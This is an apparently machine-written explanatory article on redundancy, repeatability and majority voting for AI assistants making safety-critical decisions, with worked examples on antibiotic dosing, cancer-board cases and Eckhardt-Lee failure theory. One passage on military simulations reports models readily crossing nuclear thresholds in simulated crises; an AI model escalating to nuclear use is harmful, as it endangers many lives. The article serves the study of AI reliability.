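# Redundancy and internal-consistency checking in AI systems for safety-critical decisions

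## What inconsistency and redundancy mean in an AI assistant

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one way to do or check a task, so that a single failure need not make the whole system fail. Internal-consistency checking means comparing outputs that ought to agree and treating disagreement as a sign of error. Engineers now apply both to AI assistants, which advise people or act for them. These assistants are built on language models, AI systems trained to continue text, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions. This inconsistency matters most in safety-critical decisions, where an error can cause death, injury or comparable damage.

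Suppose a doctor in intensive care asks an assistant for a daily dose of meropenem, an antibiotic. The patient is a two-year-old girl who weighs 10 kg and is on a machine that filters her blood because her kidneys are failing. The assistant recommends 1,000 mg. A minute later, a colleague sends the same request, word for word, and the assistant recommends 400 mg.

These two answers are invented, but real assistants do give inconsistent doses. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this case and two others like it on the free versions of six assistants between July and September 2025. When one user sent an identical request three times, the daily dose varied by 0 to 1,000% relative to the lowest answer. From their reading of the literature, the investigators judged the right dose to be 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day as a continuous infusion, or 800 to 1,200 mg a day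 for this child. By that standard, 1,000 mg is about right, while 400 mg is half the lowest acceptable dose and might leave the infection untreated.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

The two doses are an inconsistency between repeated runs, since the same input produced different outputs. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, which proposes a way to measure the variability of language models in medicine, calls consistency across runs under the same conditions "repeatability" and consistency when the conditions change "reproducibility".

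An assistant is inconsistent across wordings when it gives different answers to requests that mean the same thing. For example, one doctor writes "a 10 kg girl on CRRT" (continuous renal replacement therapy), another writes "a girl on continuous dialysis, weight 10 kg", and the assistant gives them different doses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures sensitivity to wording as the ratio of accuracy on reworded tasks to accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can hide inconsistency, because it stays at 1 if rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

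An assistant can also contradict itself within one answer. In a reply that Hambrick and colleagues describe, the assistant Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for the 10 kg child and said this was 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour. Claude's figure would be right in milligrams per hour, so it apparently did not divide by the child's weight. A nurse who set the pump from the hourly figure would deliver more than 3,000 mg a day, ten times the daily dose recommended in the same reply.

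The remaining kind of inconsistency is between the reasoning and the recommendation. In the plainest case, a reply would calculate a dose of 1,000 mg and then recommend 400 mg. The same Claude reply contains a subtler case. It correctly worked out how fast the machine would clear the drug, took further quantities from a published model, and then gave a dose without showing how it followed from any of them. Hambrick and colleagues think this appearance of rigour may be more dangerous than no answer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count even a correct answer as a failure if it follows invalid reasoning.

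### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T, the "temperature", is a setting the operator chooses. A program called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text as input, so an early draw affects everything after it.

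Suppose that when the model is about to write the dose, it gives "400" a probability of 0.6 and "1,000" a probability of 0.4. Two identical requests will then get different doses with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%.

An operator can turn off sampling by setting the temperature to 0, so that the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, or can keep sampling but fix the seed, the starting value of the random-number procedure. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed determines the output only if the model, input text, decoder and numerical environment also stay the same. An assistant that looks up laboratory results may receive a new value between requests. If it then gives a different dose, that is not an inconsistency, because the model was working from different inputs.

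Even at temperature 0, though, repeated runs differ in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

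Thinking Machines Lab attributes the change in the order of additions from one run to the next to batching. For language models, it rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel and adds up whichever finish first, because repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software splits up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with four numbers. When the batch holds one request, two processing units share the work and compute (a+b)+(c+d). With four requests in the batch, one unit adds the same four numbers from left to right. The last digits can differ, and occasionally that is enough to swap the two top-scoring tokens. So the doctor's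 answer can depend on how busy the server was, which the doctor cannot see or control.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the company's fix, which forces the same order of addition at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The first difference was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, small rounding differences in early tokens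 can lead to different chains of reasoning and change the accuracy of the answers.

The fix slows the model down. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor, a job of 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds by default, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used serving program, reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% and extending exact repetition to sampled text with a fixed seed. LMSYS still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. One reason may be that a single request can slow down others on a shared server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced all eleven requests in its batch through the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%.

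Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this by processing each prompt alone and then padding every batch to one fixed size. They report 15 to 324% more throughput than the earlier kind of fix. Their guarantee covers only one combination of model, hardware and software, so doses could change again if a hospital's supplier upgrades its servers.

### Repeatable and wrong

Suppose the supplier does all this and the dose assistant becomes fully repeatable. Because "400" had the higher probability, every request for this child now returns 400 mg. Under sampling, 40% of requests got the right dose, and a doctor who asked twice had a 48% chance of seeing two different answers and becoming suspicious. Now no request gets the right dose, and asking again returns the same wrong answer. If the correct dose had been the more probable one, the same change would have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. Repeatability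 locks in the more probable answer, whether or not it is correct. A wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked is called a self-consistent error.

The formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for consistency of outcomes shows the separation. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and score the task (2p − 1)². The sampled dose assistant, right 40% of the time, scores 0.04, while the repeatable one, wrong every time, scores the maximum of 1. Three different wrong doses would also score 1, because the formula uses only success or failure. The researchers deliberately treat consistency as independent of capability and measure accuracy separately.

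Hambrick and colleagues found something similar in real assistants, though they tested only three patient cases and call their study exploratory. Microsoft's Copilot and Claude each matched the literature-based dose in 69.3% of cases. Yet when one user asked three times, an average of 1.5 of the three possible pairs of answers were identical for Copilot, compared with 0.25 for Claude. Whether the two assistants were equally accurate also depends on the reference used. Against Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals use, Copilot matched in 69.3% of cases and Claude in 27.7%.

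Consistency and correctness are related. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* tested an assistant for dosing an anti-rejection drug in simulated patients. After its developers gave the model stricter instructions, identical answers to repeated cases rose from 77.3% to 86.7%, and adherence to the dosing protocol rose from 73% to nearly 92%. If the protocol had been wrong, the same instructions would have made the assistant's answers more consistently wrong.

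Consistency is worth measuring mostly because it can be checked when the decision has to be made. Nobody at the bedside knows the correct dose for certain, but anyone can see that two answers differ. Harm depends not only on whether the answer is correct but also on what people do with it. A wrong dose injures no one if a pharmacist intercepts it, and a correct one does no good if the doctor has learned to ignore the assistant.

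### The basic arrangements

The simplest form of redundancy is to run identical copies of one system and compare their outputs. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a version in which the system accepts a result only if the copies agree, and a person can review the rest. Its examples include the paired chips in Tesla's driving computer. The guide lists extra running cost and delay as drawbacks. Identical copies are meant to catch random faults in one copy, such as a failing chip or, in a language model, an unlucky token sample. They are poor at catching errors that the copies share. In the dose example, two sampled copies agree in 52 of 100 cases, and in 36 of those they agree on the wrong dose. With sampling off and rounding controlled, the copies must agree unless the hardware fails, so the comparison can catch only hardware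 faults.

Diverse versions with a voter are meant to catch design errors. The hospital might run two language models from different companies and a conventional dosing program, then pass all three outputs to a voter, a component that selects one, for instance by majority. If one model learned from an outdated dosing table, the other two systems can outvote it. Diversity, the deliberate difference between versions, helps only to the extent that the versions do not fail on the same inputs. When they fail together for a shared reason, engineers call this common-cause failure. The voter also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. Hambrick and colleagues had to create a category of "partial" concordance for answers with the same daily total but a different interval or infusion time. A voter that ignored the difference would treat one large injection and a slow infusion as the same treatment.

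Another arrangement pairs a producer with a checker. The producer, here the assistant, proposes a dose, and the checker only accepts or rejects it. The checker may be another language model or a few lines of ordinary code, and it is meant to catch violations of rules stated in advance. For the contradictory meropenem reply, a program that recalculated the hourly rate from the daily dose and the weight would have found the tenfold error. But if the assistant had then corrected its arithmetic and kept its dose of 320 to 400 mg, the same program would have accepted the underdose. Catching the underdose requires a different rule, such as a permitted range of 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, and a range suited to this child would be wrong for many other patients.

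A fallback is the safe action a system takes when a voter or checker finds no acceptable output. Its purpose is to keep a detected fault from causing an injury. In an assistant, the fallback is often abstention (refusing to answer), usually with referral to a person. Pan and colleagues count a justified abstention as reliable behaviour, equal to a correct answer. For the child with an infection, however, giving no dose is unsafe, so a sensible fallback would be something like a standard starting dose from the hospital's protocol and a call to the pharmacist. This assumes a pharmacist is available, but Hambrick and colleagues observe that assistants may appeal most in places with little access to specialists, which are also the least equipped to notice a subtle error.

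### What each kind of evidence can establish

Probability theory can show how much a set of versions would gain if their failures were independent, or correlated to a given degree, but the actual correlation has to be measured. Laboratory experiments measure it by giving models questions with known answers, so researchers can score both agreement and correctness, though on test questions rather than patients. Safety arguments are written cases that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They list the assumptions the conclusion needs, and are only as strong as the support for the weakest one. Clinical trials compare care with and without a mechanism, so they come closest to showing an effect on harm, though only for the product and clinics in the trial.

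Operating records cover real use over long periods, including failures that nobody thought to test for. They can be used to calculate a failure rate only if they also record exposure, such as the number of doses recommended or miles driven. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports that lack such a count to classify causes, but not to calculate rates. They also note that evidence of any kind may no longer hold after a change to the model, the prompt or a connected tool, so someone has to test the affected parts again.

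## How inconsistent current assistants are when tested

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more capable models are also more consistent. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents, which are assistants that use tools such as a web browser or a booking system to carry out tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

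The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, so that differences between runs came from sources such as rounding rather than random sampling. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, do not offer that setting and ran at their defaults.

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (whether accuracy holds up under rewording, tool failures and changed data formats) and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success). The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophic failure.

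### How the consistency score works

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is again the share of runs that succeed. An agent that solves a task 4 times in 5 scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. The formula is a rearrangement of 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a success-or-failure result and 0.25 is its maximum, reached when p is one half.

Two agents can each be right 60% of the time but differ widely in consistency. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks on every run scores 1 for consistency, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04 over many runs. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it could fail any task.

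Five runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's true success rate p, and the error inflates the scores of inconsistent agents on average. If the runs are independent, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5 instead of (2p − 1)². This gives 0.49 instead of 0.36 for p = 0.8, and 0.2 instead of 0 for p = 0.5.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models they tested. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. How much this matters depends on whether a developer counts success as solving a task at least once or every time. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but on all five only 33% of the time. The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them, and on the GAIA benchmark their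 computing use varied widely between identical runs.

Users may still have benefited despite the flat trend. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful, but its consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0. Some models in the study were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

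Surprisingly, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more in how they solve a problem because they have more ways of solving it. But a weak model can also appear consistent because it keeps failing. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents try to reconstruct electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins, two models had small gaps between their two runs only because both runs scored near zero. Both explanations may apply, and the consistency score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

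The other parts of the reliability score improved unevenly. Most models still performed well when the researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. But several became markedly less accurate on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instructions. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write five versions of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users.

Recent models estimate their overall success rate more accurately than earlier ones, but on GAIA their confidence has not become better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying their failures. A hospital that planned to send only low-confidence answers to a pharmacist would need confidence scores that identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

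The researchers list several limits. The two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents face, the models ran in only one agent program per benchmark, and another language model judged safety violations. Running the models at temperature 0 may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be at the most accurate settings. Readers found an error in the outcome-consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that version need checking.

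### Newer models

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested three models the study did not include, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on expert-written programming tasks, with five runs per task and partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on slightly more runs than GPT-6 Astra (26.6% against 23.4%) but was less consistent. Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, and 9 of those (19%) on all five runs. Astra fully solved 36 tasks at least once, and 15 of those (42%) on all five. A user who can check several attempts might prefer Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

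Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied most between runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 13.6 for Opus 5.5 and 7.3 for Astra. Yet its average score over the whole benchmark was the most stable of any model, at ±0.4, because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out. Comparing only repeated benchmark averages would therefore make the model that varied most within tasks look the most consistent.

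*ChiProgramBench* gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 two runs on each of 18 tasks. Astra passed both runs on 5 tasks and Opus 5.5 on 6. These tests used different tasks and measures than Rabanser and colleagues did, so the results cannot be added to the 24-month trend. They show that the newest models can still succeed on one run and fail on the next, at least on hard engineering work.

Consistency also depends on the program around the model. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) asked eight recent models to sort customer feedback into themes and found that the themes changed between runs. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, labelling each record against a fixed list of themes cut the changes by 86 to 88%. Customer feedback is not safety-critical, though the researchers suggest the same approach for incident records. A fixed list also makes reports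 comparable even if its themes are poorly chosen.

### Repeated questions in medicine

Three groups of researchers have put the same clinical question to assistants several times. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) used four short hospital cases, each ending in a yes-or-no decision. The researchers chose decisions on which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ, such as whether to give blood to a heart-failure patient whose haemoglobin has dropped just below the usual threshold. In March and April 2025 they put each case to each of six assistants five times, in a fresh session each time.

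Some assistants changed their recommendation in two of the five runs, or 40% of the time, which is the most possible because at least three of five yes-or-no answers must agree. Of the 24 combinations of assistant and case, 12 gave the same answer every time, 6 split four to one and 6 split three to two. On average, 85% of an assistant's answers matched its own majority, compared with the 69% expected from coin flips. The assistants also disagreed with one another about whether to restart a blood thinner before sending home a patient who had just had a bleeding ulcer treated, with only three of the six usually recommending it.

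OpenEvidence, an assistant specialised in medicine, never changed its recommendation. Its answers were brief and sounded certain, but in the ulcer case it was the only assistant that did not mention the patient's risk of stroke, the reason for giving a blood thinner. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fully consistent in another case, advising every time against discharging a patient whose kidney test result had risen slightly. Landon and colleagues say it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

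Real cases give a better idea of what doctors might see. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 107 consecutive cases of liver, bile-duct and pancreatic cancer that a specialist board at one South Korean hospital had discussed. They gave each model a written summary of each case four times, through the ordinary consumer websites, and asked it to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance or further evaluation.

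| Model | Repeat answers that differed from the first | Agreement between any two answers | First answer matched the board | Match with the board, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 48.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 64.3% |

A study that had asked each question once would have ranked GPT-4o first, although it was the least stable model and matched the tumour board less often over four runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on its first answers than on its later ones. Many published comparisons of assistants with tumour boards ask each question once, so their rankings may be partly due to chance.

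The most stable model also agreed most with the board on average, but the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have been perfectly consistent and matched the board 72.0% of the time, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's average. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that chemotherapy cases dominate the overall figures. All four models did worse on surgery, where the researchers consider the consequences greatest.

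Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, found much steadier answers. They wrote 60 short medical-ethics dilemmas and asked five models for a yes or no on each, three times at temperature 0. DeepSeek-R1 gave three identical answers in 85% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90%, GPT-5 in 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B in 100%. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, had little room to vary because it said yes to only 17% of the proposed actions, while the others said yes to 39 to 44%.

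In the last two studies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had perfect repeatability on the ethics dilemmas and 74% agreement between answers on the cancer cases. The ethics test used temperature 0, two possible answers and scenarios of about 18 words. The cancer test used default settings, five options and full case summaries. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it makes little sense to quote a model's consistency figure without describing the test that produced it.

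Assistants can also give conflicting answers to related questions. In March 2025, Böyük, Karahan Gün and colleagues asked three assistants 75 questions based on a European guideline for high blood pressure, each question once (*A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). Two cardiologists marked an answer inconsistent if its recommendations conflicted with the same assistant's answers to related questions and nothing in the scenario explained the difference. They judged 67% of Gemini's answers consistent, 60% of DeepSeek's and 47% of ChatGPT's. A yes-or-no mark for each answer is a coarse measure.

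### Military crisis simulations

Most of these tests have models choose from a few set answers, which makes disagreement easy to count. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) let models answer in their own words. The five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each model advised the president of the United States in a fictional crisis with China over the Taiwan Strait. The researchers drew 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, compared all 190 pairs, and repeated this 20 times for each model.

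The researchers compared texts using BERTScore. It uses a language model to turn each token of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and combines the similarities into a score, which is 1 for identical texts. Inconsistency is 1 minus this score. To calibrate the measure, the researchers altered answers to general-knowledge questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They interpreted 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning, and all five models exceeded that threshold.

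The measure does not weight differences by importance. In one pair of GPT-4 answers with a high score of 0.73, both turn to the United Nations and to direct or diplomatic talks. One then withdraws a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other spends $200 million on automated defences and authorises sailors to use non-lethal force. A commander would care far more about the authorisation of force than the choice of diplomatic channel, but BERTScore gives it no extra weight.

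According to the paper's abstract, inconsistency from rewording a prompt can exceed inconsistency from sampling, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and turned sampling off, the answers varied about as much as they did for one unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and much less than at a temperature of 1. Larger changes, which replaced the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised, produced as much variation as temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models. However, the researchers concede that a different crisis may call for a different response. The experiment does show that turning off sampling does not make the advice consistent if two officers phrase the question differently.

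Later military simulations with newer models measure other things and do not repeat this test. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises, and all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Payne warns that a model which appears restrained in one context may behave very differently in another. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied the language of the prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in Touchent's tests, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Language should not affect the decision, but this result does not show how much the same model's answers vary when an officer repeats a question.

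### When variation is legitimate

Whether variation is a fault depends on how many answers are acceptable. If a question has only one right answer, at least one of two different answers is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the rate at which pairs of answers disagree. GPT-4o's answers on the cancer cases disagreed in 32% of pairs. If each case had a single right treatment, at least 16% of its recommendations would be wrong.

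The cancer cases often have no single right treatment. Jo and colleagues stress that the board's decision reflects local practice and the patient's circumstances as well as medical evidence, and that other expert teams have disagreed over whether a pancreatic tumour is operable. They also sorted plans by their first treatment, so a model that proposed chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as disagreeing with a board that chose immediate surgery, even though both plans included removing the tumour. All four models' first answers differed from the board's decision in 17 cases, none of which were among the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons judged impossible to remove. Such disagreement was more common where the board had been unsure, but that estimate rests on only seven cases.

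Landon and colleagues accept that models, like doctors, will vary on questions with several defensible answers. They note that earlier studies, mostly of questions with clear answers, generally found assistants more repeatable. They worry that a doctor who asks once sees a single recommendation, with no sign that another run might have reversed it. None of the assistants pointed out that the cases were matters of judgement. A reply that set out both options and the reasons for each would be more useful than either recommendation alone, and it could be the same on every run.

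Variation can be unfair even when both answers are acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies it on two, under the same policy. Two customers in the same position could be treated differently for no good reason, and so could two patients with the same bleeding ulcer. But the researchers regard variety as a benefit in a brainstorming tool. Variation in how an agent reaches a correct result is also mostly harmless, although it makes the work harder to audit.

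None of the three repeat-query studies tested the same clinicians on the same case several times, so they do not show whether assistants' answers vary more than doctors' do.

### From test results to real decisions

These results cannot be used to estimate a rate of harm. The cancer board made its decisions without seeing the models' answers, so none of the reversals that Jo and colleagues recorded changed a patient's treatment. Their study did not assess safety, how clinicians would interact with the models, or patient outcomes. Mitsuyama and colleagues did not define correct answers or test effects on clinicians or patients. Böyük and colleagues leave open whether differences in consistency affect patient safety.

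An inconsistent answer changes a decision only if someone asks an assistant a question to which its answers vary, receives the less common answer, and acts on it without a colleague or a second source intervening. The tests measure only how often answers vary, mostly on questions that researchers picked or wrote. Landon and colleagues chose hard judgement calls, so their 40% may not apply to routine questions. Jo and colleagues used every eligible case from a year of one board's work, which is closer to real demand, but doctors may not consult an assistant about every case, or may describe the patient in a few hurried words.

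Rabanser and colleagues also say that their scores do not measure reliability in the engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a given period under stated conditions. Calculating that for an agent would require an agreed definition of failure and a record of the requests people actually make, and neither exists yet for open-ended assistants. They also say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts without review.

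## What probability theory says redundancy can achieve

If one assistant is too unreliable to act without review, a hospital could run three versions and act on the majority answer. Suppose each version recommends a wrong dose with probability p, and the versions fail independently, meaning that learning that one has failed on a case does not change the odds for the others. (The consistency score used p for successes, but from here on it is a failure rate.) The vote fails if exactly two versions are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total probability of failure is 3p² − 2p³.

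For p = 0.05 this gives 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, so wrong doses fall from 50 in 1,000 to about 7. With five versions they fall to about 1 in 1,000.

Voting helps only if the versions are right more often than wrong. If each version fails with probability p = 0.5, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.5 for the vote. At p = 0.6 it gives 0.648, which is worse than a single version. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) traces the principle to Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Under that theorem, if each vote is independent and more likely right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as votes are added.

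The formula also assumes that the versions are equally good. If one version fails 1% of the time, the other two fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails 1.18% of the time, so the hospital would do slightly better with the best version alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though shared errors also contributed to that result.

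Two versions can give different wrong doses, such as 400 mg and 4,000 mg, so that neither dose has a majority. The formula counts this as a failure, but a hospital with a pharmacist on call can treat the disagreement as a warning, so its rate of unnoticed errors would be lower than 0.00725.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Engineers took the independence assumption from hardware, where copies of a part wear out at different times. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the assumption is likely to fail for programs, even when the teams that write them never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate programs tend to fail on the same hard ones.

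Their model starts from the population of all programs that teams might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of that population that fails on x, which later researchers call its difficulty. Now pick two programs at random. On any given input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives E[θ²], the mean of the squared difficulty. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and E[θ] is just the average failure rate p. Therefore:

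P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, only the p² term would remain. The variance term is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 10% of patients are hard cases, on which each version has a 50% chance of failing, and that no version ever fails on the rest. The average failure rate is again 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Two versions fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, ten times the 0.0025 expected if their failures were independent. If one version fails, the patient must be a hard case, so the chance that the next version fails rises from 5% to 50%.

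A two-out-of-three vote on a hard case fails with probability 3(0.5)² − 2(0.5)³ = 0.5. Hard cases make up 10% of patients, so the vote fails on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of all patients, the same rate as a single version. Adding more versions doesn't help, because if each version independently fails on half of the hard cases, a majority vote among any odd number of them also fails on half.

The result depends heavily on how the failures are spread. In every row below, a single version fails 5% of the time:

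| Share of inputs that are hard | Failure rate on hard inputs | Two versions both fail | Vote of three fails | Vote of five fails | Vote of very many fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.25% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8.3% | 60% | 3% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, voting still removes more than a third of the errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the share of the improvement expected under independence that voting achieves. Here voting would cut the failure rate by 4.3 percentage points if failures were independent, but it cuts the rate by only 1.9, so the effectiveness is 44%. In the fourth row, voting raises the failure rate, and adding versions raises it further.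 In the last row, every version makes the same error every time, so voting cannot correct it.

Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Eckhardt and Lee showed that as the number of versions grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of inputs with θ above 0.5, plus half the share with θ exactly 0.5. If θ never exceeds 0.5, a vote is on average at least as reliable as one version. If θ is above 0.5 for some inputs and below it for others, adding versions beyond some number can make the vote less reliable. In one of their examples, the best number is seven.

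Eckhardt and Lee also tried a more favourable case, in which a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and θ never exceeds 0.1. Five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but the independence formula predicted more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion required 17 versions instead of the predicted 5. They chose these difficulties for illustration because they had no data on real ones.

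### Deliberately different methods

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods (*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*). Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function, θA and θB. A version built by method A and one built by method B both fail with probability pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB). The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, zero if the two difficulty functions are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

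Suppose 10% of patients are hard for method A and 10% are hard for method B, and each method fails half the time on its hard patients and never on the rest. If no patient is hard for both, the methods never fail together and the covariance is −0.0025. For them to fail together no more often than independent methods would, at most 1% of all patients can be hard for both, which is a tenth of each method's hard cases. A patient who is hard for A must therefore be no more likely than anyone else to be hard for B. If the methods share half their hard cases, they fail together 1.25% of the time, five times the 0.25% expected under independence.

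A language model and a conventional dosing program might come close to this if the model fails on unusual wording and the program fails on unusual combinations of conditions. Both would still fail if someone recorded the patient's weight wrongly. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the theory to image recognition, lists three conditions that diverse design choices must meet to reduce common failures. The choices must be logically unrelated, their failures must have different causes, and they must be equally good.

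In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see no way at present to justify claiming negative covariance for a real system. But diversity can help without negative covariance. Because the average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair.

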